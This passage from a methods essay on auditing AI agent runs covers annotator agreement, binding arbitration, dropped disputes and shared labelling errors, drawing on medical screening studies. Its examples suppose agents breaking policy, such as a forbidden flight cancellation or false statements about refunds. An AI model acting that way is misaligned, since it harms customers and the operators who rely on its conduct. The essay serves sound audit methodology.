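The last count in the first row follows from the others, because annotator 2 passed 147 trajectories and annotator 1 flagged ten of those. The disagreements about losing track of the stage nearly cancel out, so both annotators' rates are about 20%. Annotator 1 flagged ineffective recovery much more often than annotator 2, in 28% of trajectories compared with 18%. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled all of the study's trajectories. Its published accuracy figures imply that it flagged ineffective recovery in 42% of these 185, more than either human. The study's overall rates for this failure come from the model's labels, so they are probably too high by both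 annotators' standards.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by testing whether the two annotators' labels are related on the disputed items alone. This test works only with at least three categories, because two people who disagree on a yes-or-no question always give opposite answers. For such questions, an auditor can instead compare, for each agent, the number of runs that only A flagged with the number that only B flagged.

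### Weak labels behind a pooled figure

Kappa in the study by Li, Paik and Sui ranges from 0.79 for pointless repetition down to 0.47 for "other", a label for failures outside the five kinds. The average of 0.66 doesn't show how weak the "other" label is, and that label affects the main result. In their own system, LocalLSTC, 41.7% of runs had at least one of the five failures, compared with an average of 63.7% for four existing systems. About 12.5 points of that 22-point reduction come from extra runs with no unresolved failure. The other 9.4 points come from runs that still failed, but whose failure the model classified as "other".

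LocalLSTC's higher success rate on the benchmark's automatic test, 47.6% against 35.2%, supports the first part of the reduction. The evidence for the second part is much weaker. The human annotators put 28 trajectories under "other" between them and agreed on only ten. The sample was also small for this label. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives a rule of thumb that chance alone should produce at least five agreements on each label. Given how often these annotators used each label, chance would produce about two agreements on "other" and more than seven on every other label.

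*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports an even wider range. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled 10,000 chatbot conversations for types of failure that users tend not to point out. Pooled kappa was 0.81, but the average across labels was 0.60. Kappa was 0.92 for confident wrong answers that the user accepted and 0.32 for conversations that drifted away from the user's goal, although the models gave the same answer on drift 94% of the time. Since neither annotator was human, these figures do not measure how well people would agree.

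The high pooled figure also depended on what the models read. It was 0.81 when both read the same short report of features that three models, including these two, had already tagged, but 0.52 when they read the conversations themselves. Potts and Sudhof chose the report method because agreement was higher but, as with shared drafts, higher agreement does not establish that the labels are more accurate.

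An auditor who finds a label with low agreement can either avoid drawing conclusions from it or merge it with the label that annotators confuse it with. Merging labels after annotation can raise kappa, but Artstein generally advises rewriting the guidelines and testing them again instead, because the available options influence which one an annotator chooses.

### What to report

Readers can make these checks only if the auditor publishes enough detail. The table lists what to report and why, and checks two 2026 papers against that list. The second paper, *PhoneValue-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests AI systems that assess used smartphones from photographs and screenshots. Its labels describe phones, not agents' conduct, but the same reporting questions apply.

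| Report | Reason | Li, Paik and Sui | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa for each label, before arbitration | Pooling and arbitration both hide disagreement | Yes | For five fields, but not for the boxes drawn around defects |
| Raw agreement | Kappa does not show how many labels are in dispute | Yes | Not for each field |
| Full cross-table | It reveals one-sided disagreement | Readers can reconstruct it | No |
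| Sample size and interval | A small sample can pass a minimum by luck | 185 trajectories, no interval | 85 orders, no interval |
| Sampling method | Easy items raise agreement | Random selection of tasks within each domain | Size of the sample, but not how they chose it |
| Annotators' training and relation to the developers | Shared training or interests can raise agreement | AI researchers; relation not stated | Trained warehouse staff; relation not stated |
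| Number of codebook rounds | Repeated rounds on the same items inflate agreement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share of items arbitrated | It shows how much depends on the third annotator | No arbitration described | 7.4% |

The entry on training and relationships is based on a warning from Krippendorff in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. Annotators who know each other well, have a stake in the outcome or received thorough but undocumented training can agree often, even when people who had only the written instructions might not reach the same labels.

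Li, Paik and Sui report a kappa of 0.75 for the label that marks any of the five failures, but they give no interval. The simple formula gives one from about 0.66 to 0.85, so the true value could be below 0.667 or above 0.8. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 185 trajectories come from five systems attempting the same 37 tasks.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they report no intervals, no kappa for the defect boxes and no label frequencies for the items that two people labelled. They also say that their written protocol does not formally state that annotators were blinded to the systems' outputs. The missing frequencies are a particular problem because readers cannot tell whether a kappa of 0.81 for cosmetic damage reflects a varied sample or one dominated by minor wear.

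Im's study of tau2-bench covers more of the list than either paper. Readers can use the published labels to build the cross-table for each question and repeat an analysis with either annotator's answers. In the study, 22% of labels went to adjudication, three times the share in *PhoneValue-Bench* and enough that the method of settling disputes can change the result.

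## How a third annotator settles disagreements

Double coding leaves some runs with two different labels, but an auditor needs one label per run to calculate a misbehaviour rate. In the earlier example of 200 runs, annotators A and B both flagged 30 and disagreed about another 30. Depending on how the auditor settles those disputes, the misbehaviour rate could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the disputed runs counts as misbehaviour, to 30%, if they all do.

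### What makes arbitration binding

In binding arbitration, two annotators label every run independently and lock their answers. If they agree, their shared label is final. If they differ, a third annotator, the arbitrator, reads the run and decides the final label, whether or not the first two accept it. Researchers usually call this adjudication, but they also use that word for meetings where the annotators settle disagreements themselves, as Im's two annotators did. An audit report should therefore state who decided the final label when annotators disagreed.

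The table compares arbitration with four alternatives for 200 runs with 30 disputes. A reading means one person labelling one run.

| Method | What happens to a disputed run | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Binding arbitration | A third annotator decides | 430 |
| Consensus discussion | The first two talk until they agree | 400, plus the discussion |
| Majority vote | Three people label every run, and the most common label wins | 600 |
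| Advisory review | A third person gives an opinion, but the first two decide | 430, plus the discussion |
| Discarding | The auditor removes the run | 400 |

Discussion is useful while a codebook is still changing, but the annotators may not reach agreement. An advisory reviewer gives another opinion but leaves the decision to the two annotators who disagreed.

### When arbitration matches a majority vote

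For a yes-or-no label, an arbitrator who has not seen the first two labels produces the same result as a majority vote among three annotators who each label every item. A third label can't change the majority when the first two annotators agree, and it decides the majority when they disagree.

Arbitration gets this result with less reading. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice risks and act safely. To check its automatic judges, three annotators independently labelled 84 agent actions as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on 70 actions and split two to one on 14. Two of the three, chosen at random, would have differed on about nine of those 14. If those two had labelled every action and the third had read only the ones they disagreed on, the labels would have been the same, with about 177 readings instead of 252.

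The two methods give the same labels only if the arbitrator labels a disputed run as they would in an ordinary batch. The auditor can encourage this by mixing in runs on which the first two annotators agreed, without saying which are which. A full third set of labels would also show how often the third person disagrees with both of the others, which can't be measured if they label only the disputed runs.

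With more than two categories, all three annotators can choose different labels. In Shang and colleagues' study, this happened with 4 of 77 actions that annotators sorted into six types, such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing, and with 7 of 82 passages of reasoning that they rated on four levels of risk awareness. Reviewers assigned the final labels in unresolved cases.

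An auditor should choose a rule for three-way splits before labelling begins. The simplest is to let the arbitrator's label stand, but then the result depends on who arbitrates. Suppose A sees no violation, B sees a minor one and the arbitrator sees a serious one. The run counts as serious, but it would have counted as no violation if A had been the arbitrator. Taking the middle label gives "minor" whoever arbitrates. That works only for ranked categories, and types of action, such as asking for confirmation or refusing, have no ranking.

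### What the disagreements are about

Moll and colleagues recorded what their arbitrator found in each dispute. Before scoring their agent, they needed reference answers to 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Two of four oncologists answered each question from the patient's records without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on 326 questions, and both declined to answer another 29. A senior haematologist reviewed the remaining 145, settled 143 and declined to answer two.

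| What the haematologist found | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same thing | 56 | 39.2% |
| One contained an error that would not change a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| The answers had different consequences for the patient's care | 12 | 8.4% |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 10 | 7.0% |
| One oncologist had declined to answer | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both were right but gave different amounts of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

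In nearly four in ten disputes, the oncologists differed only in how they wrote the answer. One might have abbreviated a term that the other spelled out, for example. If these cases counted as agreement, the oncologists would have agreed on 76.4% of the questions instead of 65.2%. An audit with fixed yes-or-no labels would avoid most disputes of this kind, so a larger share of its disputes would probably be about substance. The 12 clinically significant differences made up only 2.4% of all the questions, but a wrong final answer could do the most harm in those cases. The haematologist alone sorted the disputes into these categories, and another doctor might have sorted them differently.

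### What the arbitrator sees and may answer

Moll and colleagues showed the haematologist both answers side by side, with any comments and the documents the oncologists had selected as evidence. This helps when one annotator has found something the other missed. Suppose A flagged the forbidden flight cancellation and cited the purchase date, while B overlooked the date in a long tool result. An arbitrator who sees A's citation can check the date at once, but one who hasn't seen the earlier answers may overlook it too.

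However, an arbitrator who has seen the first two answers does not give an independent third reading. They may favour the more confident explanation or defer to a respected colleague. Removing names helps prevent deference, but it doesn't stop a confident explanation from swaying the arbitrator. Moll and colleagues used only the open design, so their study cannot show whether a blinded arbitrator would have decided differently. An auditor can combine the blind and open designs by having the arbitrator commit to a label before seeing the first two answers, then read the annotators' reasons and either confirm or change it. Keeping both of the arbitrator's labels shows how often they changed their decision after reading the reasons.

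An auditor can also require the arbitrator to pick one of the two existing labels. Every final label then has the support of two people, and three-way splits cannot occur. But an arbitrator who thinks both labels are wrong must still endorse one of them, for example when A blames step 6 for a failure, B blames step 9, and the arbitrator traces it to step 4. The haematologist in the myeloma study was free to give a third answer.

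Sometimes the record does not contain enough evidence to settle a disagreement, for example because the log cut off a tool result. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, describes a review in which a third expert settles disputes from the original sources. Unresolved cases stay "pending", and reviewers do not automatically treat missing evidence as a "no". For example, an applicant may have a required certificate that their CV does not mention.

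Allowing the label "undecidable" prevents false certainty, but it also lets the arbitrator avoid deciding hard cases. The auditor must then choose how to count the undecidable runs. Suppose the arbitrator of the 30 disputes finds 12 violations and 12 harmless runs and calls the other six undecidable. The violation rate is 21% if those six count as harmless, 21.6% if they are left out and 24% if they count as violations. Reporting the whole range shows readers how much the six runs affect the rate.

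It also helps to record why a case was undecidable. Shang and colleagues dropped eight of their 251 sampled items. Four had no clear user request in the scenario, and the other four had more than one defensible label. A clearer scenario would fix the first problem, while the second needs a new rule in the codebook.

### Expertise and written reasons

The myeloma study used a senior doctor as its arbitrator. Hu and colleagues, whose annotators were graduate students, mention only "a third annotator". Expertise matters when a dispute depends on specialist knowledge, but if one annotator has overlooked a line, a careful peer can find it at lower cost. A senior arbitrator may also decide from professional experience rather than from the codebook, which makes the labels harder for others to reproduce.

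The most senior person available has often also helped write the criteria. The haematologist who arbitrated for Moll and colleagues had drafted the questions and trained the four oncologists. Nobody independently reviewed the decisions, which Moll and colleagues list as a limitation. Taking the arbitrator from a separate group would reduce this dependence on one person's view.

Written reasons let other people check a decision and apply it to similar cases. For example, in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, a benchmark of how AI agents pass information to one another, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement that two services communicate on port 8080, and annotators judged whether an agent had accepted it. The agent asked whether traffic on that port went both ways. One annotator took the question as a sign of doubt and answered "no". Mazumder and colleagues explain that the right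 answer was "yes", because the agent was already planning firewall rules around port 8080. Annotators can learn from this explanation, but not from the label alone, that relying on a claim counts as accepting it.

Hu and colleagues had annotators cite the steps that supported each label, which gives an arbitrator something specific to check. People can invent reasons after deciding on instinct, so a persuasive explanation does not prove that the decision was right. Writing reasons also takes time, but a sentence or two for each of 30 disputed runs is little extra work.

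### What a binding decision secures and costs

Binding arbitration guarantees that labelling ends, provided the rules cover cases the arbitrator cannot decide. It also prevents bargaining, because neither annotator can overrule the arbitrator by holding out. In a discussion, the more senior or stubborn annotator can win by waiting for the other to give way, or the two might trade concessions across runs. Nobody could detect either from the final labels.

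The drawback is that one person's reading becomes the standard. In the myeloma study, the haematologist settled 143 of the 469 reference answers, or 30%. In the example with A and B, the violation rate would be 30% if the arbitrator upheld every disputed flag and 15% if the arbitrator rejected them all. Real arbitrators are unlikely to be so extreme, but a smaller leaning would also affect the rate.

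An auditor can look for an arbitrator's leaning toward upholding or rejecting flags by counting how many disputed flags the arbitrator upheld. A second arbitrator can also decide a random sample of the same disputes without seeing the first one's decisions. Dividing the disputes among several arbitrators makes the results less dependent on one person, but similar runs may then get different labels.

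The first two annotators cannot reopen a binding decision, but the auditor can still correct a plain mistake, such as a decision entered for the wrong run. Yang and colleagues keep a reason and a version history for every confirmed change. Even careful work may need correction. When the haematologist examined why the agent's answers differed from the reference answers, 11 of the reference answers were found to be wrong.

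### Why the original labels stay on file

The arbitrator's decision belongs in a separate field, next to the two original labels. Shang and colleagues stored their final labels this way and did not change individual annotators' labels to match. If the final label replaced both originals in the example, A and B would appear to agree on all 200 runs, and kappa would be 1 even though neither annotator had become more reliable.

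Comparing each annotator with the final labels also inflates agreement, though less obviously. If the arbitrator upholds half of the disputed flags from each annotator, A and B each match the final label on 185 of the 200 runs. Their kappas with the final labels are 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.57 between A and B. The kappas are higher because the final label is a copy of theirs on the 170 runs where A and B agreed.

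An auditor should calculate kappa only from the labels given before arbitration. Yang and colleagues do this for six kinds of label and report values from 0.80 to 0.92. Readers also need the original labels to repeat the analysis with each annotator's answers.

### What happens when disputed items are dropped

Mazumder and colleagues had two reviewers check each benchmark task that a language model had drafted. If the reviewers gave conflicting labels, they discussed the task, and it was dropped if they could not agree. Dropping disputed tasks makes sense for a benchmark, because an unclear task is a poor test and the designers can write another. In an audit, the runs have already happened, and the auditor wants to know how often the agent misbehaved across all of them.

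Dropping disputed runs leaves a sample with too many easy runs. In the example, 17.6% of the 170 undisputed runs contain a violation, compared with 22.5% of all 200 runs when the arbitrator upholds half of the disputed flags. Dropping disputed runs would benefit an agent whose violations are mostly subtle more than one whose violations are blatant.

The 31 questions that Moll and colleagues excluded because they had no agreed or arbitrated answer also came from the harder part of their set. None were among the 200 questions that a single document could answer. Of the 31, 21 came from the 200 questions that required the oncologists to combine information from different dates or documents, and ten came from the 100 that applied medical criteria across the record. Among the remaining questions, the agent matched the reference answers on 86% of the easiest and 65% of the hardest. Excluding so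 few questions probably had little effect on its overall score. If it had done as well on them as on others of the same difficulty, its score would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower.

Dropping disputed items can inflate an automatic judge's score much more, as in the test by Nepal and colleagues that left out messages on which the annotators had differed. Shang and colleagues compared the votes of five language models with the final human labels. When all five models agreed, they matched the human label on 84 of 86 items. When they split but one label still won, that label matched on about 64% of 140 items. These disputes were between models rather than people, but the results show how much a score can depend on which items the evaluator keeps.

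### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object that a single final label discards useful information. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise, which hides an item's true label, from signal, which reflects real differences in how people understand it. They describe three groups of tasks. In the first, such as counting a name in a document, anyone can observe the answer, so disagreement means somebody made a mistake. The second follows written guidelines but leaves room for reasonable disagreement. The third, such as identifying sexist language, requires people to draw on their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreement in the first group. In the other two, they would remove as much error as possible and preserve the disagreement that remains.

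An agent audit can include all three kinds of task. Anyone can see in the log whether the agent called the cancellation tool. Whether it broke the policy depends on written rules that may be open to interpretation, and whether it was disrespectful depends partly on the reader. If four in ten customers would find a reply offensive but the arbitrator does not, the final label leaves out those customers' view.

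Kraus and Kroll also warn against writing ever more detailed rules to force agreement. They describe a scheme for classifying violence on television that produced high agreement but put a show of funny home videos in the same category as an action crime series.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a method that keeps disagreement in the score. It estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error and uses those rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label. Suppose 20% of runs contain a violation, and A and B each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless runs. If A flags a run and B passes it, the probability of a violation is:

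(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.31

The run then adds 0.31 to the count of violations instead of 0 or 1. If A wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless runs, A's flag would be stronger evidence and the run would add 0.82.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested how much rankings of AI systems changed when they removed some annotators at random. For chatbot answers, where annotators were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, their method gave more stable rankings than majority vote. For conversations rated for abuse, where annotators were unanimous 78.4% of the time, both methods gave the same perfectly stable ranking. Majority vote was slightly more stable on a small set of medical summaries.

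The method needs more labels than double coding provides. With two annotators and a yes-or-no question, the table of counts gives three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the violation rate and two error rates for each annotator. Many combinations of these values fit the counts equally well, so the result depends on the auditor's starting assumptions. The method also assumes that annotators err independently, which may be false if they trained together.

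Even with enough labels, an audit must sometimes reach one verdict. An airline can rank agents by fractional scores, but it must decide whether a particular run failed before asking engineers to fix the problem. The airline also wrote the policy and has the authority to decide what an ambiguous refund rule means, whereas nobody has the authority to decide whether a joke is offensive. Many disputes don't involve deep differences. The haematologist attributed only ten of the 143 settled disputes to an ambiguous question or record.

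An auditor who keeps all the original labels can use the final label to decide what to do about a run and still report how many annotators disagreed with that label.

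## What arbitration does to errors in the final labels

Arbitration gives every disputed run a single label, but it does not correct runs on which the first two annotators made the same mistake. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many mistakes the annotators share and how often the arbitrator labels the disputed runs correctly.

### Three equally accurate annotators

Let two annotators and an arbitrator each label a run correctly with probability p, and let their errors be independent. The final label is right if both annotators are right, which has probability p². It is also right if only one of them is, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and the arbitrator then makes the correct choice:

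probability that the final label is right = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p = p²(3 − 2p)

If each person is right 90% of the time, the result is 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.972. Errors fall from 10% of labels to 2.8%. For 1,000 runs, the outcomes are:

| First two annotators | Arbitrator | Final label | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Does not see the run | Right | 810 |
| One right, one wrong | Right | Right | 162 |
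| One right, one wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 18 |
| Both wrong | Does not see the run | Wrong | 10 |

A better arbitrator could correct the 18 errors in the third row but not the ten in the last, so even a perfect one could raise accuracy only to 99%. An arbitrator who was right on half of the disputed runs would leave accuracy at 90%, the same as a single annotator's. Disputed runs are probably harder than average, so the arbitrator may well be right less often on them than on a typical run. If the arbitrator were right on 70% of them, the final labels would be 93.6% accurate.

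Arbitration can also make labels less accurate. If a type of run misleads most readers, so that each person labels it correctly only 40% of the time, the formula gives a final accuracy of only 35%.

### The effect on rare violations

Annotators A and B from the earlier example each catch 80% of violations and clear 98% of harmless runs. An equally accurate arbitrator settles their disputes in the set of 10,000 runs, 200 of which contain a violation. The table also shows the results if the auditor skips arbitration and counts every run that either annotator flagged.

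| | One annotator | Flagged by either | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 160 (80%) | 192 (96%) | 179 (89.6%) |
| Harmless runs flagged | 196 | 388 | 12 |
| Reported violation rate | 3.6% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Share of violation labels that are right | 45% | 33% | 94% |

The arbitrator reads 448 runs, or about 4.5% of the total, and only 64 contain a violation. The other 384 are false alarms by one annotator, and the arbitrator wrongly upholds 2% of these, or about eight. A and B also share four false alarms, so about 12 remain in the final labels. Arbitration thus turns labels with a kappa of 0.35 into a list of violations that is nearly all correct.

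The improvement in violations caught is smaller. A and B both miss eight, and the arbitrator wrongly dismisses another 13. The final labels omit about 21 of the 200 violations, or 10.4%. The reported rate of 1.9% is close to the true 2% partly because the 12 false alarms offset some of these omissions.

### When the annotators share errors

These results assume that the two annotators err independently. Suppose the codebook omits a type of misconduct, such as false statements about a refund, that accounts for 50 of the 200 violations, and both annotators pass all 50 of those runs. They handle the other 150 as before. After arbitration, the audit catches 134 of the 200 violations, or 67%. A perfect arbitrator would raise this only to 72%, because the 50 runs never reach arbitration.

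The problem does not show up in the annotators' results. The annotators now disagree about 432 runs instead of 448, so raw agreement rises slightly, and 92% of the final violation labels are still correct. The reported violation rate falls to 1.5%, which an auditor could mistake for good behaviour by the agent.

Shared false alarms instead make the list of violations less accurate. If half of each annotator's 196 false alarms fell on the same runs, the audit would end with about 102 false alarms rather than 12. Only 64% of its violation labels would be right, and it would report a violation rate of 2.8%.

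Annotators may make the same errors because they learned the same reading of the criteria, but some items also mislead annotators who work separately.

### Retinal photographs

Doctors grade diabetic damage to the retina from photographs. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists independently grade 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale. The specialists then discussed every image they had graded differently until they reached consensus. Discussion to consensus differs from binding arbitration, but both reopen only disputed items.

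The consensus identified 210 images with moderate or worse disease. Before the discussion, individual specialists had flagged 74% to 82% of these, and a majority of the three had flagged 88%. Discussion therefore added 25 cases that a majority vote would have missed and removed ten that the majority had flagged. It evidently changed the minds of some specialists who had been in the majority.

However, the specialists' consensus served as the correct answer. They never reopened an image that all three had graded alike, so any mistake they shared counts as correct. Their true accuracy could be lower than these figures.

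Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the consensus graded the same images, which gives a fairer test of whether errors are independent. Each flagged 75% or 76% of the 210 diseased images. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have flagged about 85%, and it actually flagged 84%. Individual ophthalmologists also wrongly flagged between 0.9% and 2.5% of the other 1,600 or so images. If these errors had been independent, the majority vote would have wrongly flagged only one or two images, but it wrongly flagged 31.

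A specialist reviewed all 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus at any level of the scale. In 39 cases the reason was an artefact, such as dust on the lens that resembled a sign of disease. The ophthalmologists had graded 33 of those too severely. Dust looks the same to every reader, so people can share this error without influencing one another. The cancellation tool's success message could mislead two auditors in the same way.

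Label errors also affect tests of automatic graders. Krause and colleagues compared an older and a newer model by how reliably each ranked diseased images above healthy ones, where 1 is a perfect score. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 when measured against the specialists' majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against their consensus. The less careful majority-vote labels had made the improvement look smaller than it was. An auditor with a limited budget could reserve the most careful arbitration for runs that will test an automatic judge.

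### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening in England follows nearly the same procedure as an audit with arbitration. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides. Biopsies and later diagnoses provide evidence about who was right, which agent audits usually lack.

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women. The first reader recalled 4.76% of them, and at least one reader recalled 6.19%. After arbitration, the recall rate was 4.08%, below the first reader's rate. Double reading still found more cancers than the first reader alone, because the second reader was the only one to flag 627 of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected. In the agent example, arbitration likewise lowered the reported rate while catching more violations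 than one annotator. The 7,055 do not include cancers that both readers missed or that arbitrators dismissed.

Some screening programmes instead follow up every woman recalled by either reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, this increased the number of cancers found among 99,013 women from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842. An audit might accept a similar trade if missing a violation would be much worse than investigating a harmless run.

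Later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that screening missed. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women. The two readers disagreed on about 3.4% of them. Screening found cancer, or doctors diagnosed it within three years, in 11,860 women. The programme had not recalled 2,070 (17%) of these women.

Not all of these were reading errors, because a tumour may be invisible or absent at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined earlier mammograms from 119 women whose cancer appeared between screenings. Radiologists found visible signs in 37, or 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified eight of 46 such cases as clearly missed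 and 19 as showing no sign of cancer, with the rest in between. The 17% is therefore not comparable with the 10.4% of violations missed in the agent example. A complete trajectory normally contains the evidence for a violation, so auditors could have avoided more of their shared errors than radiologists could.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, provide the clearest evidence of where errors arise. They followed 45,602 women for 39 months and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases again. The published percentages imply these counts for two human readers:

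| When the cancer was found | Cancers | At least one reader flagged | Arbitrators recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 |

In this study, far more cancers went undetected because neither reader flagged them than because arbitrators dismissed them. Neither reader flagged 320 of the 723 cancers, so no arbitrator could have caught them, though many may have been impossible to see. Arbitrators dismissed another 56, but they also reduced the share of healthy women recalled from 8.7% to 3.5%.

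Warren and colleagues also tested an AI system in place of the second reader. The first reader and the AI together flagged 44 of the 136 cancers that appeared between screenings, more than twice as many as two human readers did, but only 12 of the 44 were still flagged after arbitration. Across all three groups, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Their scepticism was often reasonable, as they also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases with a recorded tumour location, the AI had marked the wrong place. A more sensitive second annotator adds little if the arbitrator cannot see why a flag is right, which is another reason for annotators to cite their evidence.

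Arbitrators also see mostly harmless cases. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that a third reader in the Coventry area settled 5,635 disputes, which led to 1,519 recalls and 128 cancer diagnoses. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports 815 disputes at another unit, which led to 312 recalls and 40 diagnoses. An arbitrator who rejects most flags may therefore be doing the job well, but may also become too quick to reject the next one. Neither count includes cancers in women whom the arbitrators did not recall, so neither shows how often arbitrators rejected a flag too quickly.

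Arbitration is also less useful if one annotator copies the other. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. Cooper and colleagues point out that copied recalls bypass arbitration. Among women recalled after arbitration, 22.1% had cancer where the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% otherwise. Screening centres that blind their readers may differ in other ways, so blinding may not explain the whole difference. Audits have the same problem, because a false alarm that the second annotator copies becomes an agreed violation.

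### Discrepant analysis

Rechecking only disagreements can also bias an estimate of accuracy. Laboratories often compare a new diagnostic test with an established method, then recheck the samples on which the two differ. Using the results to correct the new test's score is called discrepant analysis. The score can rise when a recheck supports the new test, but it cannot fall, because nobody rechecks the samples on which the two methods agree and may both be wrong.

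*Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* shows how this works. The panel, which detects microbes that infect the brain and its lining, gave 10 apparent false positives and 11 apparent false negatives. Seven of the 21 samples were too small to retest. Further testing supported the panel on five of the false positives and four of the false negatives. The original method may have been wrong in those nine cases, but the investigation could not reveal cases where both methods made the same mistake.

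An agent audit can introduce the same bias when it tests an automatic judge. Suppose a judge and an annotator each mislabel 100 of 1,000 runs, and 50 of these errors coincide because the auditor tuned the judge on that annotator's labels. They agree on 900 runs, so the judge initially scores 90%. An expert then correctly settles the 100 mismatches, siding with the judge on half of them. The judge's score rises to 95%, although it still labels only 90% of the runs correctly.

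In *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, a supervisor or laboratory director also played this role, reviewing the images of bacterial cultures on which software and technologists disagreed. Such a review helps explain errors, but it can distort the accuracy figures. A laboratory can avoid this by following *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which describes the investigation of discrepancies but calculates accuracy from the original results. An auditor can likewise report the judge's score before and after the expert's review.

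### Sending agreed runs to the third annotator

An auditor who mixes agreed runs in with the disputed ones can also use the third annotator's labels to look for shared errors.

When violations are rare, a third annotator can read every run that both A and B flag, which here is only 132 of 10,000. One of the two screening centres studied by Warren and colleagues similarly arbitrates recalls even when both readers agree. If the third annotator disagrees with A and B, the run should get another review rather than an automatic change of label, because 128 of the 132 runs contain a real violation. A third annotator who misses a fifth of violations would wrongly reject about 26 of those 128.

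Agreed passes are much harder to check because there are 9,420 of them. The auditor can draw a random sample and use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n when a sample of n items contains no errors. If 300 runs contain no errors, the limit is 1%. That would still allow about 94 missed violations among the 9,420 runs, nearly half of the 200 in the whole set. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 runs with no errors. The third annotator would also wrongly flag about six of every 300 harmless runs, so someone would need to check those flags before counting them as errors.

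Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, applied this remedy to labels from a language model. CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and they checked whether the materials for its 1,507 tasks were consistent. The same model assessed every task in two separate rounds, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the rounds disagreed. Ding and Wu did not treat agreement on the other 1,400 as proof of accuracy.

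Two people therefore reviewed 90 of the agreed tasks without seeing the model's labels. They sampled a larger share of the tasks marked inconsistent than of the others. Two labels were wrong, both among the 25 sampled from a group of 149 tasks whose supposedly fixed software appeared to retain a relevant flaw. Weighting the errors by the size of that group gives an estimated overall error rate of (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The reviewers found no errors among 40 tasks marked consistent, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% for that group's error rate, or about 85 of its 1,134 tasks.

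The two errors also revealed rules in the criteria that the auditors could state more clearly. In one, the model had relied on an incomplete patch and missed a later repair that was already in the delivered software. In the other, it had applied a task description to a function that the description did not cover.

An auditor can find more errors per run by choosing suspicious-looking items from those the annotators agreed on. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, did this while building a safety dataset for requests that combine text and images. Annotators decided whether an assistant should allow a request, help with a warning, ask for more information or refuse. They also judged whether proposed answers were fit to send. Two of five annotators independently labelled each of 27,819 items, and a language model assessed the same items separately.

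Adjudication covered the 4,032 items on which the two humans disagreed and another 932 on which they agreed but the model differed. For each item, a lead adjudicator and a second language model each proposed a label. The three annotators who had not labelled the item then voted between the proposals without knowing who had made them. The extra 932 items increased the number adjudicated by 23% and gave the team a chance to correct errors that the usual procedure would have left uncorrected.

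Breast screening offers some evidence of what such a check can find. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 1,345 cases for an extra human review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancers that routine reading had missed. That is about 122 reviews for each extra cancer, but most reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. In a simulation, a stricter threshold flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers.

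A model can reveal errors that both humans made only where it disagrees with their labels. The dataset from He and colleagues contains another 22,855 items on which both humans and the model agreed, and all three could be wrong about some of them. Checking a random sample of these items would help estimate how many. The auditor should also avoid using the corrected labels to test the model that chose which items to review, since this would repeat the bias of discrepant analysis.

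Neither selection method helps if the third annotator applies the same incomplete codebook. In the earlier example, that person could read all 50 runs with the omitted type of misconduct and pass every one. To find such gaps, the third annotator also needs the original policy and permission to report problems the codebook has no label for.

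## When annotators agree because they share the developers' reading

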